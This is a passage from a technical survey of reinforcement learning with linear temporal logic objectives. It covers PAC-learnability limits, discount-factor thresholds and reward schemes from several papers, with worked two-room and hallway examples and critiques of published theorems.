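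Suppose that an algorithm outputs a new policy after every sample and guarantees, with probability 0.9, that at most N of all its policies are not ε-optimal. We can choose d so small that the first 2N + 1 samples from M1 contain no collapse with probability at least 0.9. Then, with probability at least 0.8, these samples contain no collapse and most of the first 2N + 1 policies are ε-optimal for M1. Samples without a collapse look as if they came from M0, so if the algorithm ran in M0, most of its first 2N + 1 policies would be ε-optimal for M1 with probability at least 0.8. The same argument applies to M2. But for ε below 0.5 no policy is ε-optimal for both M1 and M2, so the two outcomes exclude each other and their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

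This theorem is weaker than that of Yang and colleagues. It shows that no algorithm works for the whole class of safety formulas, and its proof needs only one formula on which every algorithm fails. The proof can be adapted to reachability. Yang and colleagues show that every algorithm fails on each infinite-horizon formula separately, which lets them say exactly which formulas are learnable. Their theorem also covers learners with a generative model, while the learner in *A Framework* can only act and reset.

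*A Framework* also concludes that no PAC algorithm exists for long-run average rewards, because such rewards can express safety goals. The difficulty therefore comes from the infinite horizon, and replacing the LTL formula with an average reward would not remove the difficulty.

### Why small errors matter more over an infinite horizon

Suppose a learned model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most η at each step. Over H steps, these errors change the probability of any event by at most H · η. With η = 0.0001 and H = 100, this is 0.01. Errors in discounted rewards also stay small, because distant rewards count for little. Over an infinite horizon, H · η has no upper limit, and the probability of staying safe can drop from 1 to 0.

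*A Framework* calls an objective robust if the optimal policy for a sufficiently accurate model is always near-optimal in the real MDP. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety is not. The paper shows this with an MDP in which the best policy stays safe with probability 1. For any d > 0, one can change the MDP's transition probabilities by at most d so that every optimal policy for the changed model stays safe with probability 0 in the original.

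Sampling can introduce such an error in the two-room example, where each "fast" move slips into the trap with probability 0.001. If the learner tries "fast" 500 times, it sees no slip with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61. In that case it estimates the slip probability as 0, which has the same effect as rounding it down. "Always fast" then has the same value as "always slow" in the estimated model, although the real value of "always fast" is 0.

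We could tell the learner to prefer "slow" when the two actions tie. This would work here, but it would fail in a building where "slow" is the action that occasionally slips. More data would help if the learner knew how much to collect. It has a 0.99 probability of seeing at least one slip in 4,603 fast moves, but calculating that number requires knowing that the probability of slipping is 0.001. After 500 fast moves without a slip, the learner can conclude with 95 percent confidence that this probability is below 0.006, and after 500 million, that it is below 0.000000006. "Always fast" still has the value 0 for every probability in that range except exactly 0.

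### How existing algorithms behave as p falls

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when p is smaller. They ran 15 algorithms in Mungojerrie, a software toolbox for RL with such objectives. Each algorithm combined one of five ways of turning a formula into rewards, including that of Bozkurt and colleagues, with one of three standard learning methods: Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA.

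The first test used the formula "F goal" in one of the hallway MDPs, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, the researchers repeated the training to estimate the probability that the learned policy is within 0.1 of the optimum, stopping when the standard deviation of this estimate was at most 0.01.

For each p, the probability of success rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to reach a success probability of 0.9. Yang and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. The two descriptions are compatible if "exponential" refers to growth per step on their scale, where each value of p is a fixed fraction of the previous one.

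The second test used a grid with trap cells from a 2014 case study by Dorsa Sadigh and others. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays where it is, so here a larger p makes the task harder. The researchers varied p between 0.6 and 0.9 and used up to 150,000 samples. They report similar results for all 15 algorithms.

Two small environments provide little evidence about how many samples a realistic task would need, and the theorem doesn't depend on them. But they illustrate the problem facing a user whose algorithm converges in the limit. The researchers knew which curve applied because they had set p themselves, whereas a user who doesn't know p cannot tell whether 10,000 samples are plenty or far too few.

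### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every MDP. If the user knows that every non-zero transition probability is at least 0.001, the hallway argument shows only that at least 3,911 samples are necessary for δ = 0.01, a finite number the user can calculate in advance. Yang and colleagues point to algorithms that give PAC guarantees when the user supplies a minimum transition probability or a bound on how long the MDP takes to settle into a steady state.

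Knowing the transition graph would also settle the choice between M1 and M2, since the left button has an arrow to the goal in M1 and an arrow to the trap in M2. But the graph alone is not enough in general, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose either button takes the robot out of the hallway with probability p. Once the robot leaves, one button leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the trap with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The graph is now the same whichever button is better, and the best achievable value is 0.9. The learner still can't tell which button is better until it has seen the robot leave the hallway, so the necessary N still grows without limit as p shrinks.

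The theorem doesn't rule out convergence in the limit either. With probability 1, a learner that keeps trying both buttons will eventually observe one of them working, but it cannot predict when.

### Changing the objective

A designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities can still get a PAC guarantee by changing the agent's objective. The simplest change is to add a deadline, as in "reach the goal within 50 steps" or "stay out of the trap for 100 steps". Such formulas are finitary, but nothing that happens after the deadline affects whether they are satisfied. A policy that is optimal for the first 100 steps may enter the trap at step 101. A later deadline requires more samples, because the sample bound above grows with the third and fourth powers of H.

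LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, applies the usual operators to runs that end. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that with a fixed horizon, "GF a" and "FG a" both mean that a holds at the last step. "GF a" requires a to hold there because no later step remains, and "FG a" is satisfied by a single a at the end. The two-room formula "GF a and GF b" would therefore require the robot to be in both rooms at the last step, which no run can do. A designer would have to replace it with something like "visit each room at least ten times".

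Discounted LTL, which Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman proposed, has no fixed deadline. It gives each run a value between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict of true or false. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1:

- F_λ goal has the value λ^n if the robot first reaches the goal at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- G_λ safe has the value 1 − λ^n if the robot first becomes unsafe at step n, and 1 if it never does.
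- "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.

The agent maximises the expected value. If two runs agree up to step T, where T ≥ log ε / log λ and λ is the largest discount factor in the formula, their values differ by at most ε. For ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.99, T = 299 is enough. Alur and colleagues therefore treat the task as one with T steps and use an existing PAC algorithm for finite horizons. Their proof includes the whole history of labels in each state, so the number of states can grow exponentially in T. The proof shows that a PAC algorithm exists, but the algorithm would be impractical for most tasks.

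The change in meaning can be large. A robot that slips into a trap with probability 0.001 at every step, such as one that always chooses "fast", stays safe forever with probability 0, but with λ = 0.99 its expected value for G_λ safe is about 0.91. A user who accepts policies within 0.1 of the optimum would accept this one. With λ = 0.9999 its value drops to about 0.09 and the user would reject it, but T rises to almost 30,000. To choose a λ that separates safe policies from unsafe ones, the user again needs some idea of how small the slip probability may be.

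Discounting also gives positive values to contradictions. No run satisfies "G safe and F not safe" in ordinary LTL, but with λ = 0.99 in both operators, a robot that deliberately becomes unsafe after 69 steps gets a value of about 0.5, the highest possible. Such compromises can require a lot of memory. If all operators have the same discount factor, a policy with finite memory is optimal, and Alur and colleagues show how to compute it by turning the formula into a reward machine, an automaton that issues rewards. With different factors, an optimal policy may have to count without limit, and how to compute one was an open problem in 2023, even with known transition probabilities. For ordinary LTL, by contrast, we can compute the optimum from a known model but cannot learn it with a PAC guarantee.

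Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a general condition that explains these cases. An objective that assigns a number to each infinite run is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, if we allow N to grow faster than polynomially. If a program can also compute the value of a run to any desired precision, it can compute a suitable H, and the whole learning algorithm can run on a computer.

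An LTL formula gives every run a value of 0 or 1. If the formula is uniformly continuous, then for any ε below 1 there is an H such that two runs with the same first H steps must have the same value. A uniformly continuous formula is therefore finitary, which is the condition that separates the two cases in the earlier theorem.

For objectives in general, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample that assigns 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab..., in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. This objective is not continuous, but no finite MDP produces that exact sequence with positive probability, so every policy is optimal and no learning is needed. They know of no similar objective in the literature.

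Their condition covers reward machines with discounted rewards and geometric LTL, a logic that Michael Littman and others proposed in 2017. In geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at each step, so "eventually" means "before a random deadline", and an agent that reaches the goal after the deadline fails.

The condition also covers the discounted objective that Bozkurt and colleagues derive from an LTL formula, if its discount factors are fixed. An agent can therefore learn a near-optimal policy for that objective from a number of samples that the user can calculate in advance. Whether the policy is also near-optimal for the original formula depends on whether the discount factors are close enough to 1, and how close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

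## Learning without a model: turning the formula into rewards

The impossibility theorem leaves room for convergence in the limit. Most attempts to achieve it for LTL goals use standard RL algorithms, which maximise rewards, so the designer first has to turn the formula into rewards. The usual algorithm is Q-learning. For each state s and action a it stores one number, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted reward that will follow. When the agent moves from s to s' and receives the reward r, the algorithm updates this number:

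Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max over a' of Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)).

Here α is the step size and γ is the discount factor. If γ is below 1, the numbers converge with probability 1 to the values of the best policy, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning it stores no estimates of the transition probabilities. For an MDP with 1,000 states and 4 actions, it stores 4,000 action values instead of up to 4 million transition probabilities.

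To pursue an LTL goal, the agent learns on the product MDP by running the automaton alongside the environment. It doesn't have to build the product in advance, because it only needs the pairs (s, q) that it visits. A reward for each accepting transition then represents the goal. Any other model-free algorithm can use the same rewards, including one that replaces the table with a neural network.

Q-learning finds the policy with the highest expected reward. Whether this policy also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula depends on the rewards and the discount factor.

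### Why the discount factor brings back the unknown probabilities

In the two-room example, the only accepting transition leads from room a to room b. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 each time it takes this transition. Once the robot is in room a, "always slow" satisfies the formula with probability 1, and "always fast", which has slip probability p, satisfies it with probability 0.

To compare the two actions, let T be the number of steps the robot needs to get to the other room, and let g be the expected value of γ^T, counting 0 if the robot falls into the trap. A fast move takes one step and succeeds with probability 1 − p, so

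g_fast = (1 − p) · γ.

A slow move succeeds with probability 0.5, and otherwise the robot is back where it was, one step later. So g_slow = 0.5γ + 0.5γ · g_slow, which gives

g_slow = γ / (2 − γ).

Let g_a and g_b be the values of g for the actions that the robot uses in rooms a and b, and let V be the expected discounted reward starting in room a. The next reward arrives with the step into room b and contributes g_a/γ. By the time the robot is back in room a, everything that follows counts g_a · g_b as much as before. Therefore V = g_a/γ + g_a · g_b · V, or

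V = (g_a/γ) / (1 − g_a · g_b).

V increases with both g_a and g_b, so the best policy uses the action with the larger g in both rooms. This action is "slow" if γ / (2 − γ) > (1 − p) · γ, which we can rearrange to

γ > 2 − 1/(1 − p).

| Slip probability p | The learner prefers "slow" if γ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 0.9899 |
| 0.001 | 0.998999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

With p = 0.001 and the common choice γ = 0.99, "always fast" is worth 45.7 and "always slow" only 25.3. Q-learning therefore converges to "always fast", which maximizes the discounted reward but is the worst possible policy for the LTL goal. More training doesn't help, but a discount factor closer to 1 does. However, any γ below 1 is still too low when the slip probability is between 0 and (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

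Chang and Bansal recall a general result from *A Framework* that no reduction from reachability to discounted rewards preserves optimality in every MDP. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, conclude that one cannot choose a suitable discount factor without knowing the exact transition probabilities. This overstates what the user must know in the two-room example, which is only a lower bound on p if p is not 0. A user who knows only that p is either 0 or at least 0.001 can choose γ = 0.9995, and the learned policy will be optimal.

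### Rewards and penalties from Rabin pairs

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Sadigh, Kim and colleagues derived rewards from a deterministic Rabin automaton. For a pair (E, F), the agent must keep visiting F, so it receives a positive reward there, a penalty in E and nothing elsewhere. If the automaton has several pairs, the designer trains one policy for each pair and checks which policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Their algorithm estimates transition probabilities from counts of observed transitions, so it isn't strictly model-free.

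Their theorem applies only if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. They claim that for at least one pair, any algorithm that maximises the discounted reward will then find such a policy if the discount factor and the penalty are both above certain thresholds. When no policy achieves probability 1, they offer only case studies in a grid and a traffic network, where the method produced reasonable behaviour.

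Hahn and colleagues report in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this method can miss optimal policies and underestimate the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute these failures to formulas with several Rabin pairs and to end components in which the formula fails.

If there are several pairs, rewards based on only one of them can fail when different outcomes require different pairs. Suppose the formula is "FG a or FG b", and a coin toss puts the robot into one of two wings of a building. The robot can keep a true forever in one wing and b true forever in the other, so it can satisfy the formula with probability 1. But a never holds in the b wing, so the rewards for the "FG a" pair are the same whatever the robot does there. An optimal policy for these rewards may therefore fail to keep b true. The rewards for the other pair have the same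 problem in the a wing.

If the penalty is too large, the optimal policy may never leave a non-accepting end component. Take the formula "GF b and FG not c", and a robot in a lobby where neither b nor c holds. To reach a room where b always holds, it has to pass through c once. With a reward of 1 per step in the room and a penalty R for passing through c, leaving the lobby is worth γ/(1 − γ) − R, which is 99 − R for γ = 0.99. If R is above 99, the optimal policy is to stay in the lobby forever, although leaving would satisfy the formula with probability 1. The theorem allows any penalty above its threshold, so this example contradicts it as stated.

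*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) handles several Rabin pairs by adding the index of a pair to the agent's state, which multiplies the number of states by a factor only linear in the number of pairs. The convergence theorem again requires a discount factor above some threshold γ', but gives no value for γ'. Most other researchers switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which need no penalties.

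### The paper with "probabilistic satisfaction guarantees" in its title

*Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) uses a limit-deterministic automaton that may have several accepting sets, and an accepting run must visit all of them infinitely often. The agent receives a fixed reward r for visiting a set, but gets nothing for returning to it until it has visited all the others. For "GF a and GF b", the agent therefore receives r each time it changes rooms.

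The method assumes a finite environment whose current state and labels the agent can observe. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities or the transition graph. Even the labels may be random, with unknown probabilities. For example, a person the robot has to visit may or may not be in a given room. The agent uses Q-learning in episodes, which end after a fixed number of steps or when the automaton can no longer accept.

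Their main theorem states that if the formula can be satisfied, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. Since Q-learning converges to that policy, they conclude that their algorithm maximises the satisfaction probability asymptotically. The "guarantees" in the title therefore concern the limit of training. The paper gives neither a number of episodes after which the policy is good enough nor a lower bound on the satisfaction probability of the policy the user gets.

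The theorem is also doubtful. Its proof includes the claim that, for any discount factor, the discounted reward is a constant multiple of the satisfaction probability. But rewarding every change of room leads to the same comparison of g_slow and g_fast as above, so with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001 the policy with the highest reward is "always fast", which has satisfaction probability 0.

Hahn and colleagues had already published a counterexample to an earlier version of the scheme, which Hasanbeig and colleagues discuss in an appendix. A robot chooses once between left and right. If it goes right, it reaches a place where it earns r at every step with probability 1 − ν, and a dead end with probability ν. If it goes left, it is certain to enter a cycle of three steps, in which it earns r once per cycle. Going left satisfies the formula with probability 1. But its discounted reward is higher only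 if

γ² / (1 + γ + γ²) > 1 − ν.

The left side is below 1/3 for every γ below 1. If going right fails with probability 0.1, the right side is 0.9, so no discount factor below 1 makes the learner go left. A high enough discount factor would solve the problem in the two-room example, but not here, because the scheme rewards how often visits occur as well as whether they continue forever.

Hasanbeig and colleagues concede that for some values of ν no discount factor below 1 works, but reply that their algorithm also allows γ = 1 because it learns in episodes. To show that this solves the problem, they compare the first n rewards on each side and find that going left earns 1/(1 − ν) times as much as going right. However, the robot needs 3n steps to collect n rewards on the left and only n steps on the right. Over the same number of steps, going left earns 1/(3(1 − ν)) times as much, which is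 about 0.37 for ν = 0.1. If the runs never end, both expected sums are infinite at γ = 1, so they can't rank the two actions.

The paper's three experiments provide little evidence on this point. In two of them, a robot in a 10 × 10 grid has to visit one target once, keep returning to a second target and to a user, and avoid obstacles. When its movements were reliable, it needed 260,000 episodes, or about half an hour, to learn a policy with satisfaction probability 1. In the other grid experiment, each movement went wrong with probability 0.2. The robot was bound to hit an obstacle eventually, so every policy had satisfaction probability 0. After 800,000 episodes the algorithm returned the policy "closest to satisfaction", which visits more of the accepting sets than other policies do, but any policy would have maximized the satisfaction probability.

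The third experiment was a version of Pacman in which the agent has to eat two pieces of food without meeting a ghost. The ghosts chase it with probability 0.9 and otherwise move at random. The agent trained for 186,000 episodes, but the paper doesn't report how likely the resulting policy is to satisfy the formula. The only reported probabilities are 1 and 0, so the other two experiments don't test whether the algorithm can choose between policies that succeed with probabilities of, say, 0.7 and 0.9.

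### Ending the run at random after an accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues proposed a scheme in which the run ends with probability 1 − ζ each time the automaton takes an accepting transition. If the run ends, the agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives nothing and the run continues. Rewards are not discounted, so the expected reward is the probability that the run eventually ends this way. An agent that takes infinitely many accepting transitions is certain to get the reward, however far apart they are. An agent that takes only finitely many may miss it, and its chance of getting it approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1.

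*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) restates the theorem behind this scheme. There is a threshold ζ' below 1 such that for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of this reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. If the formula can be satisfied with probability 1, the best policy gets the reward with probability 1 for every ζ between 0 and 1. Every such ζ therefore works in the rooms of the two-room example, because "always slow" has value 1 and "always fast" has a lower value.

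The threshold matters when the best satisfaction probability is below 1. Suppose the robot can also choose a second building. It is certain to get into room a there, but "fast" is the only action in both rooms. The first building offers a satisfaction probability of 0.9, because of the risk at the entrance, and the second offers 0. In the second building, the probability of getting the reward is

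(1 − p)(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ(1 − p)²).

For p = 0.001 and ζ = 0.9 this is about 0.98, so the learner chooses the wrong building. With ζ = 0.99 it is about 0.83, and the learner chooses correctly. The threshold for ζ is about 0.982, and it rises to about 0.99998 for p = 0.000001. To choose ζ, the user again needs an idea of how small p may be.

Without discounting, Q-learning may also converge to wrong values. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute this to the equations having several solutions when end components remain. In the hallway with "wait" and "cross", suppose all Q-values start at 0 and α is 1 for the first update of each action. The robot first crosses and reaches the goal, so Q(cross) becomes 1. In the next episode it waits, and Q(wait) also becomes 1. After many more crossings, Q(cross) falls to the correct value of 0.9. But the update for "wait" moves Q(wait) toward the highest Q-value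 in the hallway, which is now Q(wait) itself, so it stays at 1 and the learned policy waits forever, never reaching the goal.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this by discounting at every step, but at two different rates. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B. In any other state, it receives no reward and discounts by γ, which has to be much closer to 1. More precisely, γ_B must depend on γ so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

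If the agent were in an accepting state at every step, its total reward would be (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + ...) = 1. If it needs n other steps between visits, the total V satisfies V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · γ^n · V, so

V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γ^n).

For fixed n, V approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every memoryless policy on the product likewise approaches that policy's satisfaction probability. This fixes the problem in the left-or-right example. With the settings from their experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, going left is worth about 0.998, and going right, with ν = 0.1, is worth about 0.9.

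They also prove that there is some γ' below 1 such that, for every γ above γ', the policy with the highest discounted reward has the highest satisfaction probability. In the proof, γ' must be high enough that each policy's value differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half the smallest nonzero gap between two policies' satisfaction probabilities. This gap and the number of steps n both depend on the transition probabilities. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a policy that is certain to satisfy the formula but needs 1,000 steps between accepting states has a value of only about 0.50.

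Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a robot that moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. It had to eventually stay in a safe region forever, without ever entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the learned values were close to the true probabilities in most cells. The errors were larger in two cells, which they attribute to high variance, since a run from these cells earns either 1 or 0. A second robot had to check on a baby, return to its charger and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The product built from this task's formula had 940 states.

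In the two-room example, applying the scheme to the accepting transition gives the same threshold as before. The learner prefers "slow" if γ > 2 − 1/(1 − p), whatever γ_B is. So γ = 0.99999 is high enough for p = 0.001 but too low for p = 0.000001. With the smaller p, the value in room a is about 0.9988 for "always fast" and 0.9970 for "always slow". The learner would choose "always fast", and the user would read 0.9988 as an estimate of the satisfaction probability, although the true probability under that policy is 0.

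### From discounted to average reward

The long-run average reward per step seems a better match for LTL because it ignores any finite delay, but it still rewards frequency. If the robot receives 1 for each arrival in room b, "always slow" earns an average of 0.25 per step once it is in the rooms, while "always fast" earns 0 for every p above 0 because the robot ends up in the trap. In the left-or-right example with ν = 0.1, however, going right earns 0.9 per step and going left only 1/3.

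Le and colleagues prove that no choice of memoryless rewards can solve this in general, even if the designer knows all transition probabilities. In their example, a car can stay at home or drive to a petrol station and back, and it has to visit the station exactly once. Its average reward is the reward for staying at home, whether it makes the trip once and then stays at home forever or never makes the trip. Any rewards that make the correct policy optimal therefore make never leaving home optimal too.

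A reward machine can distinguish these two policies because it has memory. In the example, it gives a reward of 1 per step once the car has been to the station, and stops if the car goes there again. Le and colleagues construct such a machine for every LTL formula. They first explain the construction for a designer who knows the transition graph. The machine tracks the automaton state and gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in an accepting end component. Every accepted run then has an average reward of 1, however rarely it takes accepting transitions.

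This isn't yet correct, because the agent may be able to stay in an accepting end component and still fail the formula. If the robot could also wait in room a, it could earn 1 per step there without ever visiting room b again. The machine therefore picks, for each state, an accepting end component in which every state has exactly one action, and permanently stops giving rewards once the agent takes a different action. In the two-room example, it rewards "slow" in both rooms. "Always slow" enters the rooms with probability 0.9 and then earns 1 at every step, so its expected average reward equals its satisfaction probability, 0.9.

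If the designer doesn't know the graph, the machine has to record which transitions have occurred in the current run. It gives rewards as if these were the only transitions, and revises its choice of end components whenever a new one occurs. A robot that always chooses "fast" at first receives a reward of 1 per step, because the two rooms look like an accepting end component until it slips. After the first slip it receives nothing, so its long-run average is 0. With probability 1, every transition that can occur again and again eventually does, so the machine gives wrong rewards only for a finite time, which doesn't affect the average.

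Le and colleagues prove that with this machine, a policy whose average reward is within ε of the optimum also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the optimum. The guarantee holds in every finite MDP, without any threshold that depends on the transition probabilities. *A Framework* had shown that no such translation exists if the machine reads only the labels, and had left open whether one exists otherwise. The machine of Le and colleagues also reads states and actions, but it can be very large. The two-room product has 8 states, 3 actions and 4 possible next states of the environment, so there are 96 conceivable transitions, and the machine may have to store any of 2^96 sets of them. If the graph is known, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

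Le and colleagues then learn to maximize the average reward by solving a sequence of discounted problems with an existing PAC algorithm. In round k the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k and the risk of failure is 1/k². Because the risks add up to a finite number, with probability 1 the PAC algorithm fails in only finitely many rounds. They also prove that once k is large enough, every successful round returns a policy with the highest possible average reward. So with probability 1, all policies after some round are optimal. They describe this as the first proof that an algorithm can learn LTL objectives in the limit while assuming only that the MDP is fully observable and has finitely many states and actions.

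The learner eventually passes k0 without knowing the transition probabilities, but the user would need to know them to tell when. With the simple reward for arrivals in room b, for example, the discount factor passes the threshold at round 1,000 if p = 0.001, and only after about a million rounds if p = 0.000001. The PAC algorithms that solve each round also usually estimate the transition probabilities, which requires storing a model.

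### Q-learning for reachability

Chang and Bansal (October 2026) return to Q-learning without a model or discounting. Their algorithm, Quasar, learns the highest probability of reaching a goal. It fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of all other terminal states at 0, then uses the update from the beginning of this section with γ = 1 and no other rewards.

Quasar's guarantee places one condition on the MDP: no end component may contain a non-terminal state. The hallway with "wait" violates it. When the condition holds, every run ends with probability 1 and the equations have only one solution, as in a collapsed model. Chang and Bansal prove that, under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration, the Q-values then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value eventually becomes and remains optimal.

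The proof uses the time until a run ends in place of a discount factor. Let T(s) be the longest expected time, over all policies, to reach a terminal state from s. Each step uses up one unit of this time, so after any action the expected value of T at the next state is at most T(s) − 1. Suppose the error of the estimate in each state s is at most x · T(s). After one exact update, the error is at most x · (T(s) − 1), which is at most (1 − 1/T_max) · x · T(s), where T_max is the largest T(s). A real update uses one sampled next state instead of the exact average, but these sampling errors cancel out in the long run.

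The user can run the algorithm without knowing T_max, but would need it to judge how far the algorithm has progressed. At the jammed door, each push has a total probability of 0.0000002 of opening the way to the goal or the trap, so T_max is 5 million. Each update, even if exact, might then reduce the error by only one part in 5 million.

Because of the condition on end components, the designer must again know something about the MDP. Chang and Bansal note that collapsing end components turns any MDP into one that meets the condition, and they did this for three of their nine benchmark models before training. But finding the end components requires knowing the transition graph. For a formula such as "GF a and GF b", the designer also needs the graph to first find the accepting end components and declare them to be the goal. Chang and Bansal describe learning in arbitrary MDPs as the most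 pressing next step.

The experiments compared two versions of Quasar with the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, which learns a model in stages and guesses smaller and smaller values of p_min. One version updates the Q-values during each episode. The other makes the same updates in reverse order after the episode ends, so that a success at the end affects the whole path at once. Within the 36 hours allowed for each run, the reverse version brought the error of its estimate at the start state below 0.01 on all nine models, and the staged algorithm did so on two.

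On the six models in which the best policy succeeds with probability 1, the reverse version's estimates were almost exactly right within 215 samples. This speed is little evidence of what the learner has learned, because with a first step size of 1, a single successful episode sets all values along its path to 1. That is correct in these six models, but one successful crossing of the hallway would also give an estimate of 1, where the true value is 0.9. In another model the true probability is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 was already within 0.01 of it, and after 36 hours the error was still about as large as the probability itself.

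The version that updates during the episode has the same convergence guarantee. On a model of the FireWire protocol in which the goal is 76 steps away, this version's estimate was still off by 1.0 after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the goal. The reverse version needed 215 samples, a difference that cannot be predicted from the two theorems alone.

### What the user has when training stops

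Quasar stops when its updates are small, and the other algorithms in this section stop after a fixed number of episodes or when their values seem to settle. Small updates don't prove that the values are accurate, for the same reason that value iteration may stop too early at the jammed door. In their experiments, Chang and Bansal could stop based on the true error because they had already computed the true values from the known models.

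Learning produces a policy and a table of Q-values, but neither implies a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest computing this probability with a model checker such as PRISM, but that requires the transition probabilities, which the learner never estimated. If the robot in the two-room example never slipped in training, p may be 0 or very small, and the data, the Q-values and the policy may be identical in both cases. If the policy is "always fast", its satisfaction probability is 0.9 when p is 0, but 0 when p is positive, however small.

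## Guarantees from a lower bound on the smallest transition probability

A designer who knows a lower bound p_min on every non-zero transition probability can distinguish a robot that never slips from one that slips rarely. With p_min = 0.001, the slip probability in the two-room example is either 0 or at least 0.001. In the second case, the robot gets through n fast moves without a slip with probability at most

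(1 − p_min)^n.

This is below 0.05 for n = 2,995, so after 2,995 fast moves without a slip, the learner can conclude with 95 percent confidence that "fast" never slips. Without p_min, the learner could conclude from the same data only that the slip probability is probably below 0.001, and "always fast" may still have value 0.

To keep the risk of overlooking a transition below δ, the learner needs

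n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)

samples of the action, which is roughly ln(1/δ) / p_min. In a larger MDP it has to avoid this mistake for every action at once. Each action has at most 1/p_min possible next states, since their probabilities add up to 1. With 4,000 state-action pairs and p_min = 0.001, there are at most 4 million transitions, and the learner can give each of them an equal share of the total risk.

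| p_min | Samples for one transition, risk 0.05 | Samples per action for 4,000 state-action pairs, total risk 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,582 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 18,189 |
| 0.0001 | about 29,960 | about 205,000 |

Guarding against 4 million possible oversights instead of one requires only about six times as many samples, because n depends on the logarithm of the risk. Reducing p_min by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many samples.

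With enough samples of every action, the learner knows the transition graph, though it still has only estimates of the probabilities. The satisfaction probability of "always fast" jumped from 0.9 to 0 because the estimated model was missing a transition. As long as the graph stays the same and no transition probability falls below p_min, the satisfaction probability of a memoryless policy on the product changes continuously with the transition probabilities, so small errors in the estimates have a limited effect. A finite number of samples is then enough for any ε and δ, and this number can be calculated from p_min and the size of the MDP.

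### From counts to bounds

In 2019 Ashok and colleagues used this idea to build a reachability algorithm that also works for two-player games. The learner starts every run in the start state and sees which actions are available in the states it visits. It needs p_min but not the number of states.

For each action a in state s, the algorithm counts the samples, n(s, a), and how many of them led to each next state t, n(s, a, t). The observed frequency n(s, a, t) / n(s, a) may be higher than the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, provides a safety margin:

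c = √( ln(1/δ_T) / (2 · n(s, a)) ).

The frequency exceeds the true probability by c or more with probability at most δ_T. The algorithm therefore works with the lower estimate

T(s, a, t) = max(0, n(s, a, t) / n(s, a) − c).

The lower estimates for an action add up to less than 1, so some probability is left over. The lower bound on the action's value counts the leftover as certain failure, and the upper bound counts it as certain success:

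L(s, a) = Σ_t T(s, a, t) · L(t),

U(s, a) = Σ_t T(s, a, t) · U(t) + (1 − Σ_t T(s, a, t)).

Apart from this, the algorithm uses bounded value iteration as if the transition probabilities were known. Suppose the robot in the hallway has crossed 1,000 times, reaching the goal 900 times and the trap 100 times. With δ_T = 0.01, the margin is 0.048, so the lower estimates are 0.852 for the goal and 0.052 for the trap. The remaining probability of 0.096 could belong to either outcome, so the value of crossing lies between 0.852 and 0.948. After 10,000 crossings with the same frequencies, it lies between 0.885 and 0.915.

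These upper bounds depend on the trap having value 0. U(trap) starts at 1 because the trap might have an exit, and the learner uses p_min to decide when to rule this out. If p_min = 0.1 and δ_T = 0.01, it does so after 44 steps in the trap and sets U(trap) to 0. It applies the same test to "wait" in the hallway. Once it is confident enough that waiting never leads anywhere else, it lowers the hallway's upper bound to that of "cross", the best action that leads out. This has the same effect as collapsing the end component.

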